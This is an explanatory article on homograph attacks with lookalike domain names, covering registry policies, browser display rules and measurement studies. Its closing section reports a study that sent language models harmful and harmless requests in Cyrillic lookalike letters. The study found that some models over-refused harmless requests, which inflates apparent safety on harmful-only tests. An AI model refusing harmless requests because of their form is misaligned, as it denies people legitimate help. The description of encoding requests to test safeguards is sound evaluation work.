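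| Zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), which Persian needs | Deleted | Kept, in certain contexts |
| Zero-width joiner (U+200D), which Sinhala needs | Deleted | Kept, in certain contexts |

Software did not all switch to the new standard at once. If Alice's browser follows the new standard and Bob's follows the old one, she can email him a link to faß.de that takes him to fass.de instead. If a fraudster owns one of the two names, the link takes either Alice or Bob to the fraudster's site.

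Le Pochat, Van Goethem and Joosen (2019), in *Funny Accents*, found this happening in 2018. The address preußische-allgemeine.de led to one site in Chrome, which still converted ß to ss, and to another in Firefox, which did not. They examined 26 registered names with ß, and 9 had a different owner from the ss version. They also found that Apple's iPhone email program showed messages from a ß address as coming from the ss version, so the owner of straße.de could have impersonated strasse.de. Apple fixed this after they reported it.

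The Unicode Consortium published a compatibility standard that let software support both versions during the transition. Registries dealt with ß in different ways:

- The .de registry has accepted ß and ss as separate names since 2010, and did not require them to have the same owner when Le Pochat and colleagues checked.
- The .at registry kept the old conversion and does not accept ß.
- Some registries of new generic domains treat the two as variants.
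- The root-zone rules for Latin letters, from 2022, accept both but tie a name written with ss to the versions with ß.

Making them variants solves most of the problem, because if the same person owns both names, it does not matter much which one a browser chooses. The Greek registry treats the two forms of sigma this way. For the joiners, registries have to weigh correct spelling against the risk of hidden characters. The root zone excludes the zero-width joiner, but ICANN's model rules for second-level Sinhala names accept it in a few dozen listed combinations.

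IDNA2008 also removed about 8,000 characters that the old standard accepted, including capitals, punctuation and symbols such as √ and ♥. Excluding symbols and punctuation barely improved security. The Unicode Consortium cites Google data suggesting that it reduced opportunities for imitation by about 0.000016%, weighted by how often the characters occur. Most convincing lookalikes use letters or digits, which are still allowed.

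### How much abuse did researchers find?

In the first large measurement, *Cutting through the Confusion*, Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006) recorded the web traffic of a university computer science department for nine days. None of the 828 computers visited a lookalike site. If those computers were a random sample, this result would still be compatible with up to about 0.4% of computers visiting one every nine days. Computer scientists may also be harder to fool than most people.

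Holgers and colleagues also searched for registered lookalikes of the sites the department had visited, and found 237. Only 29 used characters beyond basic Latin, and the rest relied on older tricks such as replacing l with the digit 1. The researchers ran a similar search for 500 popular sites. Across both searches, about 45% of the lookalikes showed advertisements and 1.3% imitated the genuine site, but only as parodies or to warn people about such imitations. However, many people couldn't visit internationalized names at the time because Internet Explorer didn't support them yet, though it was about to.

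By 2017 such names were common. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names*, collected 1.47 million of them from .com, .net, .org and 53 top-level domains in other scripts. Of these, 6,241 (0.42%) were on security companies' blacklists. Many of the blacklisted names were not lookalikes. Chinese gambling sites, for instance, used ordinary Chinese words to attract customers.

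To find lookalikes, Liu and colleagues turned each name into an image and compared it with images of the 1,000 most visited domains. They found 1,516 matches, 100 of which (6.6%) were on the blacklists. A lookalike was about 16 times as likely as an average internationalized name to be on a blacklist, but most lookalikes showed no sign of an attack. In a sample of 100 lookalikes, 44 did not work, 30 were for sale or showed a holding page, and 11 were test pages. The researchers identified one clear attack, on the payment service Alipay.

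In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Quinkert, Lauinger and colleagues (2019) found almost 3,000 lookalike domains that targeted technology companies and financial institutions over eight months. They monitored the sites daily for more than five months and saw several cases of phishing and other fraud, including campaigns that lasted for months. Services such as Google Safe Browsing often missed these sites or listed them days or weeks later, so counts based on blacklists, such as those of Liu and colleagues, are probably too low.

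More recent studies give better evidence of who owns lookalike names than of how often people attack with them. Barnett (2023), in *IDN-tifying trends*, counted 853,000 internationalized names in .com, of which 388 resembled the names of the ten most valuable brands. Adjibi, Avgeditis and colleagues (2025), in *The Guardians of Name Street*, generated 146 million possible imitations of the domain names of the 500 largest American companies, including misspellings, words that sound the same, and names under other top-level domains. Of the roughly 403,000 that were registered, only 1,601 (0.4%) were visual lookalikes, and some of those used only ordinary letters and digits, such as capital0ne.com with a zero.

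Companies can protect themselves by buying lookalikes before anyone else does, but most lookalikes belong to other people:

| Study | Lookalikes of | Registered | Linked to the brand's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The 1,000 most visited domains | 1,516 | 73 (5%) |
| Barnett | The ten most valuable brands | 388 | 121 (31%) |
| Adjibi and colleagues | The 500 largest American companies | 1,601 | 224 (14%) |

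These shares are minimums, because many registration records don't show the owner. Liu and colleagues had records for only 1,111 of their 1,516 names, so the share among names with a record was closer to 7%. The shares differ between studies partly because the studies covered different brands, so the differences are not evidence that companies became more careful over time.

Buying every lookalike is impractical. Holgers and colleagues counted 48,552 possible lookalikes of microsoft.com alone, using the confusables list of the time. Registering them all at $15 each, a price Adjibi and colleagues give for unregistered names, would cost about $730,000. A registry could block most of them with one rule.

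### What did the rules cost people who wanted a name?

Strict rules also stop people from registering names for good reasons. Nestlé spells its name with an accent, for example, so it might reasonably want nestlé.com as well as nestle.com. Le Pochat and colleagues looked for names like this by comparing the addresses of popular websites with the titles of their home pages. They found 15,276 accented names that the owner of the plain version might want:

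| Status in 2018 | Names | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had registered it | 3,189 | 20.9% |
| Anyone could register it | 6,608 | 43.3% |
| Unavailable, or only under further conditions | 4,116 | 26.9% |
| The registry's rules on characters excluded it | 1,363 | 8.9% |

The clearest drawback of the rules is the 1,363 names they excluded. The carmaker Škoda, for instance, could not register its name with the correct spelling under many top-level domains because few registries accepted the letter Š.

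But not every owner of a plain name wants the accented one. Of the 13,913 accented names that the character rules allowed, between 11% and 14% were registered by the owner of the plain version, depending on how uncertain cases are counted. If the same share of owners wanted the excluded names, the rules stopped roughly 155 to 185 owners from getting them. This estimate is rough because demand may differ between languages and the study covered only Latin letters. Even the owners who had both names treated the accented one as secondary, since none of the plain addresses redirected visitors to it.

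Loose rules caused problems too, because people could register variants of names that others owned. At least half of the 3,189 registered names belonged to the owner of the plain version, but about 35% belonged to somebody else, usually a speculator who hoped to sell the name. Le Pochat and colleagues found none of the 15,276 names on the four main blacklists they checked, and the few warnings from a fifth service appeared to be out of date. They did find some dubious sites by hand, such as pokémongo.com, which ran a survey scam.

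Based on these figures, the choice of tool seems to matter more than how strict a registry is overall. If a registry excludes é, nobody can register nestlé.com, including Nestlé. If it treats é as a variant of e and reserves the accented name for the owner of the plain one, Nestlé can register nestlé.com and speculators can't. The drawback of the second rule is that when two people have equally good claims to different spellings, whoever registers first gets both.

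### Was the threat exaggerated?

On a mailing list for network operators in July 2005, one participant called homographs a publicity stunt and "a complete non-issue". Levine (2005), in *Mozilla Implements TLD Whitelist for Firefox in Response to IDN Homographs Spoofing*, was inclined to agree, and wrote that people were still arguing about how to prevent lookalikes "even as everyone agrees that it's impossible". Levine thought the real pressure to prevent them came from trademark owners, who had persuaded ICANN that domain names were like trademarks and that it should protect them.

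The measurements give this view some support. The Unicode Consortium likewise says that the vast majority of attacks use names with no special characters, such as security-wellsfargo.com. Someone who can't register a lookalike can choose a name like that instead, so preventing lookalikes may not prevent much fraud.

On the other hand, Quinkert and colleagues found real phishing campaigns that existing tools had missed. A few attacks can also do serious damage if the attackers choose their victims carefully. In March, The Register (2020) reported that the researcher Matt Hamilton had found a way to register convincing lookalikes in .com and other domains. Hamilton thought it likely that someone had already used the technique in "highly targeted social-engineering campaigns", though this was a judgement, not a count of victims. According to the article, such names took enough effort to set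 up that attackers would save them for valuable targets.

The defences may also partly explain the low numbers. Registries had been restricting names since the early 2000s, and browsers had begun to show suspicious ones as Punycode, which made them less useful to attackers. We can't tell from the studies how many attacks there would have been without these measures. The evidence does support Levine's view that lookalikes were a small part of online fraud, though "a complete non-issue" is too strong. It is therefore hard to justify rules that exclude ordinary letters of a language, though blocking a lookalike that nobody has a good reason to want is easier to defend.

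### Why were the rules so uneven?

A registry earns money from each name it sells, whoever buys it. If it blocks a lookalike, it loses a possible sale to a speculator or to a brand owner buying the name for protection. Adjibi and colleagues cite an estimate that companies spent about $11 million on these defensive purchases in 2014 in the .xxx domain alone. In Levine's account, registries and registrars stopped seriously opposing the trademark owners once they realised that each new domain would bring a thousand defensive registrations on its first day.

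This explains why a registry might prefer selling lookalikes to blocking them, but it doesn't prove that any particular registry chose its rules for that reason. It doesn't explain every difference between registries either. Germany and Austria share a language, but their registries disagreed about ß, and there are reasonable linguistic arguments for both choices. Rules are also harder to tighten once people hold names that would break them.

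A name's protection depended on which registry managed it. Le Pochat and colleagues cite the registries of Canada, the Czech Republic, Wales and Brazil among those that restricted or refused accented variants. Most other registries that accepted internationalized names either applied such rules only to lookalikes or had no such rules. When Liu and colleagues tried to register ten lookalikes of popular domains through the registrar GoDaddy, all ten requests succeeded. The registry for .com and .net changed its rules to stop some kinds of lookalike only after Hamilton reported them, nearly two decades after the Technion researchers had registered their imitation of microsoft.com.

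A 2018 draft of ICANN's guidelines could have made the rules more uniform. It required every registry to block variants or reserve them for the owner of the original name, and to use the same variants in all its lists. But ICANN's board deferred both requirements when it approved the guidelines in 2022. A policy team has since recommended that only a name's owner be allowed to hold its variants, using the same registrar, according to the summary in ICANN (2024).

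## How did browsers decide which names to show?

Because registries' rules differed so much, browser developers made their own rules about which names to trust. Unlike a registry, a browser has no complete list of names to check against. Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, which explains Firefox's rules, describes comparing a name with every other domain as impossible.

A browser can't take a name away from its owner, so its main choice is how to display it. If it shows "bücher.de" as written, a German reader sees a familiar word, but a lookalike name displayed the same way may fool somebody. The Punycode form, xn--bcher-kva.de, is unlikely to fool anyone but is hard to read. Browser developers have changed their rules for choosing between the two forms several times since 2005.

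### A list of trusted registries

In January 2005 the security researcher Eric Johanson told browser makers that Firefox displayed a fake paypal.com, spelled with a Cyrillic а, as if it were the real name. Mozilla's *Protect against homograph attacks (spoofing using punycode IDNs)* records the report and the debate that followed. Safari and Opera did the same, according to Punycoder's history of the problem, *IDN homograph attack*. Internet Explorer was unaffected only because it did not support internationalized names.

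Johanson suggested that Firefox warn users whenever an address used Punycode. A developer at Opera replied that this would be "maddening for Chinese and Japanese websurfers" and would irritate many Europeans too. The developer thought registrars should limit the combinations of characters they accepted. Another participant pointed out that people don't read confirmation alerts, and proposed a banner that would appear only when the browser suspected fraud, with a button to overrule it. Chrome later adopted something similar.

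Blocking unusual characters would not have been enough. One participant searched Unicode's data and counted 2,661 possible clashes between characters from different scripts. Excluding characters that no domain name was likely to need still left 462.

Mozilla instead trusted particular registries. Firefox would show internationalized names only under top-level domains on a list, which had 21 entries when Levine reported the change. To qualify, a registry had to publish the characters it permitted and have procedures to stop different owners from getting names that looked the same. Each registry had to apply for itself, and Mozilla sometimes required it to tighten its rules first. Firefox showed Punycode under every other top-level domain. It also had a list of characters it would never display, such as those that resemble the slash and the dot in a web address.

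The list protected users fairly well, and every copy of Firefox treated a name the same way. But Firefox showed many honest owners' names as Punycode because their registry had not applied to join the list or had weak rules. ICANN was also about to approve many new top-level domains, and Mozilla did not expect to keep up with them.

### The languages a user reads

Other browsers based the decision on the user's languages instead. Until version 51, Chrome displayed a name in its own script only if the user had added the name's language to Chrome's settings. According to a message in ICANN's mailing-list discussion *IDNs and homographs attacks*, few people knew about this setting, so most users saw Punycode. Once Internet Explorer supported these names, it used the languages installed on the computer.

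Someone who cannot read Cyrillic gains nothing from seeing a Cyrillic name, and hiding it removes a way to deceive them. But language settings are a poor guide to what a person can read, because many Russian speakers use an English version of Windows and people share computers. The owner of a Cyrillic name also can't know how many visitors will see it properly, which Mozilla called "an intolerable element of uncertainty".

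The approach also does not help people who read the script, since a Cyrillic а looks just as much like a Latin a to a Russian reader. Japanese has the same problem within its own writing system, which uses both the character 口 (mouth) and the syllable ロ (ro). The two are hard to tell apart in most fonts.

### A rule on mixing scripts

In 2012 Mozilla began judging names by the characters in them. The Unicode Consortium grades strings by which scripts they combine, and Firefox applied a grade called "moderately restrictive" to each label, meaning each part of a name between the dots. A label passes if all its letters come from one script, or from one of the usual combinations for Chinese, Japanese or Korean, which may include Latin letters. A label also passes if it combines Latin with one other commonly used script, except Cyrillic or Greek. Mozilla hoped that people who know a script would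 notice near-lookalikes within it.

Gervase Markham, who was responsible for Mozilla's policy on these names, defended the plan on a mailing list in *Proposed new Firefox IDN display algorithm* (2012). A critic objected that Mozilla had no hope of assuring site owners that every visitor would see their names correctly. Markham replied that Mozilla would then settle for making sure "the problem is not our fault".

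Firefox kept its list of trusted domains alongside the new rule, and displayed any name under them without further checks. Verisign, the registry for .com and .net, soon asked to have its domains added because its own limits on mixing scripts were stricter than Firefox's. Mozilla's *Add .com, .net, .name to IDN TLD whitelist* records an objection that attackers would most likely target .com, but Markham added it anyway. In 2013 Johanson protested on Mozilla's bug tracker that nearly all Firefox users would see Cyrillic names only in attacks, and that the browser should warn them regardless of Verisign's rules. By 2017 .com was no longer on the list.

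Chrome dropped the language settings in version 51, in 2016, and adopted almost the same rule as Firefox. *Implement a new IDN display policy* describes the change in Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based. When Chromium's developers tested the rule on about a million internationalized names in .com, it turned only 0.2% into Punycode, and 94% of those contained characters that Unicode did not recommend for identifiers. The rule affected 48 of 200,000 names in .xyz and 3 of 25,000 in .jp.

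In October 2017 Chrome moved to a stricter grade, "highly restrictive", which allows Latin letters to mix only with Chinese, Japanese and Korean scripts. Shin (2017), in *Change the script mixing policy to highly restrictive*, argued that this would have little effect under .com, .net and .org, because those registries already refused the other mixtures. The change would protect users under domains with laxer registries, and it made several special rules unnecessary. Shin coordinated it with Mozilla.

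The table applies the successive rules to five names under a top-level domain that was not on Mozilla's list:

| Name | Mozilla's list, 2005 | Moderately restrictive | Highly restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| bücher | Punycode | Shown | Shown |
| sony日本 | Punycode | Shown | Shown |
| gօօgle, with two Armenian letters | Punycode | Shown | Punycode |
| pаypal, with a Cyrillic а | Punycode | Punycode | Punycode |
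| аррӏе, entirely in Cyrillic | Punycode | Shown | Shown |

Chrome 51 already caught the Armenian "gօօgle" with a separate check for mixed-script names that look like single-script ones, but no limit on mixing scripts can catch the last name.

Unicode's software offered a check for such names, but Chrome's developers switched it off in version 51 because it flagged too many ordinary words. Chromium gives three examples of names the check would have blocked: "bücher", the Swedish "färgbolaget" (the paint company), and "рф" (Russia's Cyrillic top-level domain). The check flagged any name that could have a lookalike, even if the name didn't resemble a site that people visit.

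### The all-Cyrillic "apple.com"

*Phishing with Unicode Domains* (Zheng, 2017) demonstrated a gap in this approach. Xudong Zheng registered аррӏе.com, in which all five letters before the dot are Cyrillic. In Chrome, Firefox and Opera, it looked like apple.com. Zheng also obtained a valid security certificate, so the browser displayed the usual padlock. Such a certificate establishes that a site's operator controls the domain name, but not that the operator is the company the name suggests.

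Zheng told Google and Mozilla about the problem on 20 January 2017 and published it on 14 April. The browsers handled the name differently:

- Safari already displayed it as Punycode. Mozilla's account of Safari's policy at the time was that it simply disallowed some scripts.
- Internet Explorer displayed the lookalike only on computers with Russian or another Cyrillic language enabled.
- Google added a new check to Chrome's code on 24 March, and released it in version 58.
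- Mozilla left Firefox as it was.

Almost a year later, Krebs on Security (2018) tried an all-Cyrillic copy of ca.com, the address of a software company. Internet Explorer, Edge, Chrome and Safari displayed Punycode, while Firefox displayed what looked like the real address.

Mozilla's *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, the record of Zheng's report to Mozilla, describes Chrome's new check. Chrome's developers listed 22 Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. If every Cyrillic letter in a label was on that list, and the top-level domain was in plain letters, Chrome displayed Punycode. The check changed the display of about 2,800 of the roughly one million internationalized names in .com, slightly more than the entire version 51 policy had changed.

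This check is much narrower than the one Chrome had switched off. It applies only to non-Latin names that could pass for Latin ones. That excludes "bücher", which is written in Latin letters, and "рф", because ф doesn't look like any Latin letter.

Chrome's check also considers the top-level domain. Someone who visits a site under .рф expects Cyrillic, so Chrome displayed аррӏе.рф in Cyrillic but showed the same letters under .com as Punycode. The first version also applied to .ru, the older Russian domain, because "ru" is written in Latin letters. Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla developer, worried that many ordinary Russian words consist entirely of the 22 letters. Chrome's current rule therefore exempts .ru, .su and .ua, along with other domains that host many Cyrillic names.

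CIO, a technology magazine, noted in 2017 that the first version also did not cover the Cyrillic "apple" under the Greek and Korean top-level domains, whose users might still mistake the name for the real one. The current rule covers these cases because it requires a top-level domain that suits the script of the name.

### Chrome's rules, step by step

Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* sets out the present procedure. Chrome takes each label in turn and displays Punycode as soon as the label fails a step. Here are the steps for an honest name, bücher.de, and for Zheng's аррӏе.com:

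| Step | Chrome shows Punycode if | bücher.de | аррӏе.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | converting the label from its xn-- form produces an error | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | a character is not one that Unicode allows in identifiers | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | a character is on Chrome's own list of banned ones | Passes | Passes |
| 5 | the label mixes scripts in a way the "highly restrictive" grade forbids | Passes: all Latin | Passes: all Cyrillic |
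| 6 | it mixes two sets of digits, such as European and Bengali | Passes | Passes |
| 7 | it contains something invisible, such as the same accent twice on one letter | Passes | Passes |
| 8 | a character is out of place, such as the Catalan raised dot anywhere but between two l's | Passes | Passes |
| 9 | it is a mixed-script confusable | Passes | Passes |
| 10 | its letters all come from another script and look Latin, and the top-level domain does not suit that script | Passes | **Fails** |
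| 11 | it contains only digits and characters that look like digits | Passes | |
| 12 | it matches a pattern that Chrome's developers consider dangerous | Passes | |
| 13 | without its accents, the name has the same skeleton as a popular domain | Passes | |
| | **What the user sees** | bücher.de | xn--80ak6aa92e.com |

The result for bücher.de assumes that bucher.de is not itself a popular domain.

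Step 13 would have caught Zheng's name too, since it has the same skeleton as apple.com. Step 10 matters more for imitations of sites that aren't popular enough to be on Chrome's list, such as the Cyrillic "ѕсоре.com". Step 13 also catches names that step 10 cannot, such as googlé.com, which contains only Latin letters.

Step 13 removes accents before comparing names, so it treats more names as alike than Unicode's skeleton does, because the skeleton of é keeps its accent. If Chrome treated é and e as the same everywhere, it would hide a large share of French names. Chrome compares names only with a list of popular domains, which keeps the number of affected names small. But the step does not check who owns a name, so if nestle.com is on the list, nestlé.com will appear as Punycode even when Nestlé owns both.

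### Warnings that the user can override

Punycode helps only people who look at the address. For some names, Chrome instead fills the window with a warning before loading the page, in case the user meant to visit the better-known site. The user can go back or click "Ignore" to continue.

Chrome displays this warning if a name has the same skeleton as one of the 500 most popular domains, or as a site the user has recently spent time on. The second comparison helps protect small sites, such as a local bank, that would never appear on a list of popular domains. Chrome does all of this on the user's device.

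Several exemptions reduce the number of false alarms. Chrome lets the page load if:

- the user already visits the site often enough for Chrome to consider it familiar
- the site is itself on a list of well-known domains
- the user has already clicked "Ignore" for that site in the same tab
- the address redirects safely to the site it resembles

The last exemption is for companies that buy lookalikes of their own names. If a company owns example.com and éxample.com, a customer who knows only the first could get a warning when visiting the second. The company can prevent this by redirecting éxample.com to example.com.

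The warning Johanson suggested in 2005 would have interrupted people on every internationalized site, whereas Chrome interrupts them only when an unfamiliar name resembles a site they know or are likely to know. But two people who click on the same link may now get different results, depending on what they have visited before. Mozilla had explicitly rejected warnings that appear only for some users, because site owners could not predict what their visitors would see.

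### Whose job was it to stop lookalikes?

Zheng's report to Mozilla drew more than a hundred comments, many of them about whether browsers should deal with such names at all. Markham argued that the responsibility lay with registries, some of which already made sure that a Latin name and its Cyrillic lookalike always had the same owner. If Firefox displayed all such names in Punycode, he argued, owners at these registries would suffer because the .com registry had been careless.

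Markham also objected that Chrome's check was unfair between scripts, because it hides Cyrillic names that look Latin but never Latin names that look Cyrillic. Markham asked how English speakers would feel if Russians had invented the internet and browsers refused to display Latin names that looked Cyrillic. Veditz considered adding the reverse rule under Cyrillic top-level domains, but thought it would be fair only in a legalistic sense, given how dominant .com had been.

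One defender of Mozilla's policy had never seen anyone lose anything of value to an all-Cyrillic lookalike, and thought phishers made enough money without such names. If a site turned out to be fraudulent, Google's Safe Browsing service, which Firefox also uses, could block it for its behaviour.

Critics replied that users have no say in which registry a site chooses. Browsers had also stepped in when other parts of the system failed. For instance, Firefox had recently stopped trusting new certificates from the company WoSign after WoSign broke the rules for issuing them. Registries also have no control over the labels that a site's owner puts in front of a registered name. Even perfect registries couldn't prevent every attack, because someone who runs a public Wi-Fi network may be able to send users to a fake site under a lookalike name that nobody has registered.

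Jungshik Shin, who wrote Chrome's fix, agreed with much of Mozilla's case. Shin called the fix an "ad-hoc attempt" and would have preferred Safe Browsing to handle the problem, because it has far more information about a site than its name. But Safe Browsing could be too slow to help if someone registered a name and used it against one person within a few hours.

Mozilla's point about fairness is strong, because Chrome's check treats Cyrillic names worse than Latin ones. In .com the check affected only about 0.3% of internationalized names, though nobody in the debate knew how many of these were legitimate. The share could have been higher in domains with more Cyrillic names, such as .eu, which accepts Cyrillic because Bulgaria is in the European Union. Chrome's exemptions reduce the harm to legitimate names.

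The argument that registries should solve the problem looks weaker in hindsight, because the .com registry still allowed some kinds of lookalike names in 2020. Punycoder cites a 2022 study by the internet company Akamai, which found 6,670 active lookalike domains over 32 days and 29,071 devices that contacted at least one. The pattern of visits suggested that people had followed phishing links by mistake, but the figures do not include how many of them lost anything.

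### How many lookalikes got through?

In *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) used more than 9,000 names to test Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Edge and Internet Explorer, and the mobile versions of Chrome and Safari. The browser versions dated from January 2015 to April 2020. They entered the names into the browsers and recorded what was displayed, rather than relying on the published rules.

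Every browser's rules had weaknesses that an attacker could use to get a lookalike name displayed. The rules didn't always become stricter over time. Chrome, for example, went back to displaying some lookalikes that it had previously turned into Punycode. According to Punycoder, it did so to avoid disrupting legitimate names.

Punycoder also reports that, of 1,855 registered lookalikes in the study, Chrome displayed 64.1% as Punycode, Safari 9.7% and Firefox 6.1%. These rates depend heavily on what counts as a lookalike, and the researchers used their own program to pick the 1,855 from about 900,000 names. A reader who reviewed the study in *[Rephrasing] Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (2024) thought that most of the names Chrome had missed looked very different from the real ones, so an ordinary user might well notice. If so, Chrome was right to display some of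 the names that were counted as failures.

An exchange in 2020 partly supports this criticism. The researchers sent Mozilla a list of lookalike names that used accented and other extended Latin letters, including one with the Turkish dotless ı, and suggested that Firefox treat them as mixing scripts. According to Mozilla's *IDN homograph spoofing by mixing latin with accented latin extended glyphs*, the developers replied that accented letters are part of the Latin script, and one wrote that "it's the World Wide Web, not the English Web".

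Mozilla therefore displayed such names on purpose. If they were common among the 1,855, this policy could explain much of Firefox's low rate. Veditz added that Chrome's comparison with popular domains was the best practical solution, because it can detect an accented copy of a bank's name without hiding accents in general. The researcher who had sent the list agreed.

However, Hu and colleagues also ran a user study and found that lookalikes the browsers displayed normally were still highly deceptive. So some of the missed names may be easy to spot, but many probably aren't.

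A browser's rules also protect only what the browser displays. In 2022, according to Punycoder, the security company Bitdefender found that Outlook, Word and Excel showed the deceptive form of an address when a user hovered over a link.

### The rules in Firefox and Safari today

Since that exchange, Firefox has moved closer to Chrome. In 2022 someone reported that Firefox displayed names with ー (U+30FC) next to Latin letters. This character marks a long vowel in Japanese, but in "cocaーcola.com" it looks like a hyphen. Banning it would also have affected ordinary Japanese names that contain it.

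Firefox solved the problem in version 110, in 2023, by adopting Chrome's rule, according to Mozilla's *Adopt chromium idn_spoof_checker rules*. Chrome accepted the character between Japanese letters but displayed Punycode if it was next to a Latin letter, which a Mozilla developer called "a clever compromise". The developers also copied Chrome's test names into Firefox and switched off the tests that Firefox did not yet pass. Mozilla's *IDN spoofing with combining marks (especially i,j,l)* records that the same version fixed lookalikes made by adding small marks to letters such as i, j and l.

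As of September 2026, Punycoder describes Firefox as checking combinations of scripts, restricted characters, confusable letters and digits, and the context of combining marks. Some of these checks now depend on the top-level domain, a kind of context that Chrome began using in 2017. Safari checks which scripts a name uses and looks for particular lookalike characters, with exceptions for certain top-level domains. It has no general ban on mixing scripts. Edge has followed Chrome's rules since 2020, when Microsoft rebuilt it on Chromium.

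Mozilla never formally settled the argument over whole-script lookalikes. Its record of Zheng's report was still open in 2025, rated low severity and assigned to nobody.

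## What goes wrong when a safety rule treats too many inputs alike?

Chrome's developers switched off one check for lookalike names because it flagged too many ordinary words, such as "bücher". A safety rule for an AI system can be too broad in the same way and make the system refuse harmless requests.

A safety rule can go wrong by treating requests with different meanings as equivalent. A system that follows the rule must then give those requests the same verdict, even when only one of them deserves a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks about stopping a computer program but contains the words "how to kill a python".

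A system can also refuse everything in an unfamiliar format. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request both in plain text and in lookalike letters, which meets the requirement. If it answers "How do I boil an egg?" in plain text but refuses it in lookalike letters, its decision has changed with the form, and a tester who sends only harmful requests won't notice.

### Too much invariance in image classifiers

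The clearest analysis of what happens when different meanings are treated as the same comes from image recognition. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a classifier change its answer. The usual defence was to train the classifier to give the same answer for every picture within a set distance of the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this defence creates the opposite weakness, where someone can change what the picture shows without changing the classifier's answer.

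Their argument starts from the smallest change, of size ε*, that makes people see something different in a picture. A developer has to choose ε, the size of the changes that the classifier should ignore:

- If ε is at most ε*, some larger changes, such as moving a digit slightly to one side, leave the meaning alone but can still alter the answer.
- If ε is larger than ε*, the classifier has to give its old answer to at least one picture that now shows something else.

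An ideal distance measure would avoid this dilemma by placing each picture closer to every picture with the same meaning than to any picture with a different one. But anyone who had such a measure could recognise new pictures by copying the label of the nearest known example, so building the measure is as hard as recognising the pictures.

The experiments used handwritten digits. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, and classifiers with too much invariance still labelled it a 3. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, its label would stay correct as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 images within this limit with a program and another 50 by hand, then asked people which digits they saw. The classifier's labels matched people's answers on 63% of the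 program's images and only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that changes of this size never turn one digit into another.

Classifiers that could withstand larger changes generally did worse on such images, and a classifier with no defence agreed with people most often. Rotating and shifting the digits during training helped, because it taught the classifiers which changes are harmless. But classifiers trained to ignore large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended one.

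*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) applied the distinction to language models. It calls an error "fickle" if the model's answer changes while the meaning stays the same, and "obstinate" if the answer stays the same while the meaning changes. It proposes training that balances the two. The training examples are hard to make because even replacing a word with its synonym sometimes changes a sentence's meaning.

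Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two requests mean the same thing, just as similar pixels are a poor guide to whether two images show the same digit. Adding "process" to "how to kill a python" turns a question about a snake into one about a computer program. Translating the original question into another language changes every word but keeps the meaning. This is another reason to define the requirement by specific transformations rather than a similarity score.

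### When refusing everything looks safe

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured how much a tester misses by sending only harmful requests. They sent four open-weight models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 100 harmful requests from the public test set JailbreakBench and a harmless counterpart to each on the same theme. Then they replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes where these exist, put the result into a template that announces the encoding, and sent everything again. For both the original and the encoded requests, they computed the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

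Llama refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones when they were written in plain text, a harm gap of 82 percentage points. When the requests were written in lookalike letters, it refused 99% of both kinds, so the gap was zero.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: gap | Lookalikes: harmful refused | Lookalikes: harmless refused | Lookalikes: gap |
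|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

The four models seem almost equally safe if you look only at harmful requests written in lookalike letters. Their refusal rates on these requests differ by 8 points, and four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. Their refusal rates on harmless requests differ by 69 points. Llama would score slightly higher than Qwen on a test without harmless requests, even though Qwen still distinguished most harmful requests from harmless ones and Llama no longer distinguished them at all.

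Lookalike letters raised Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 38% to 91%, which would look like a large safety improvement on the usual test. But they also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 63%. The harm gap, which is the difference between these two rates, fell by only 9 points. That drop could be chance, so the gap alone would not reveal the problem either. A tester therefore needs to report both refusal rates as well as the difference between them.

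The models could read most of these requests. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues had them decode and restate the harmful ones, the models succeeded between 88% and 98% of the time. Each model's success rate on harmless requests was within two points of its rate on harmful ones, except for Tülu, which scored 78% on harmless requests and 88% on harmful ones.

However, the judge model also counted replies as refusals if they merely repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two other models re-labelled a sample of 200 replies and put 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals into those categories. Leaving out the replies that only repeated the request barely changed the gaps for lookalike letters. For a person with a harmless question, an irrelevant reply is as useless as a refusal, but it is weaker evidence that the model made a decision about safety.

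### The letters or the template?

The lookalike version of a request differs from the plain one in both its unusual letters and an added sentence saying that the text is encoded. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore added a third condition that puts ordinary text in the same template. The plain and lookalike figures come from new runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: template only | Harmless refused: template and lookalikes | Gap: plain | Gap: template only | Gap: template and lookalikes |
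|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 83% | 99% | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 12% | 33% | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 16% | 46% | 50% | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 12% | 64% | 36 | 48 | 27 |

Llama refused most harmless requests when the template labelled them as encoded, even though every letter was normal. The template alone accounts for 67 of the 84 points by which Llama's gap shrank, and for 28 of Tülu's 37. For Qwen, nearly all of the loss came from the changed letters rather than the template. For Mistral, the template widened the gap and the changed letters narrowed it.

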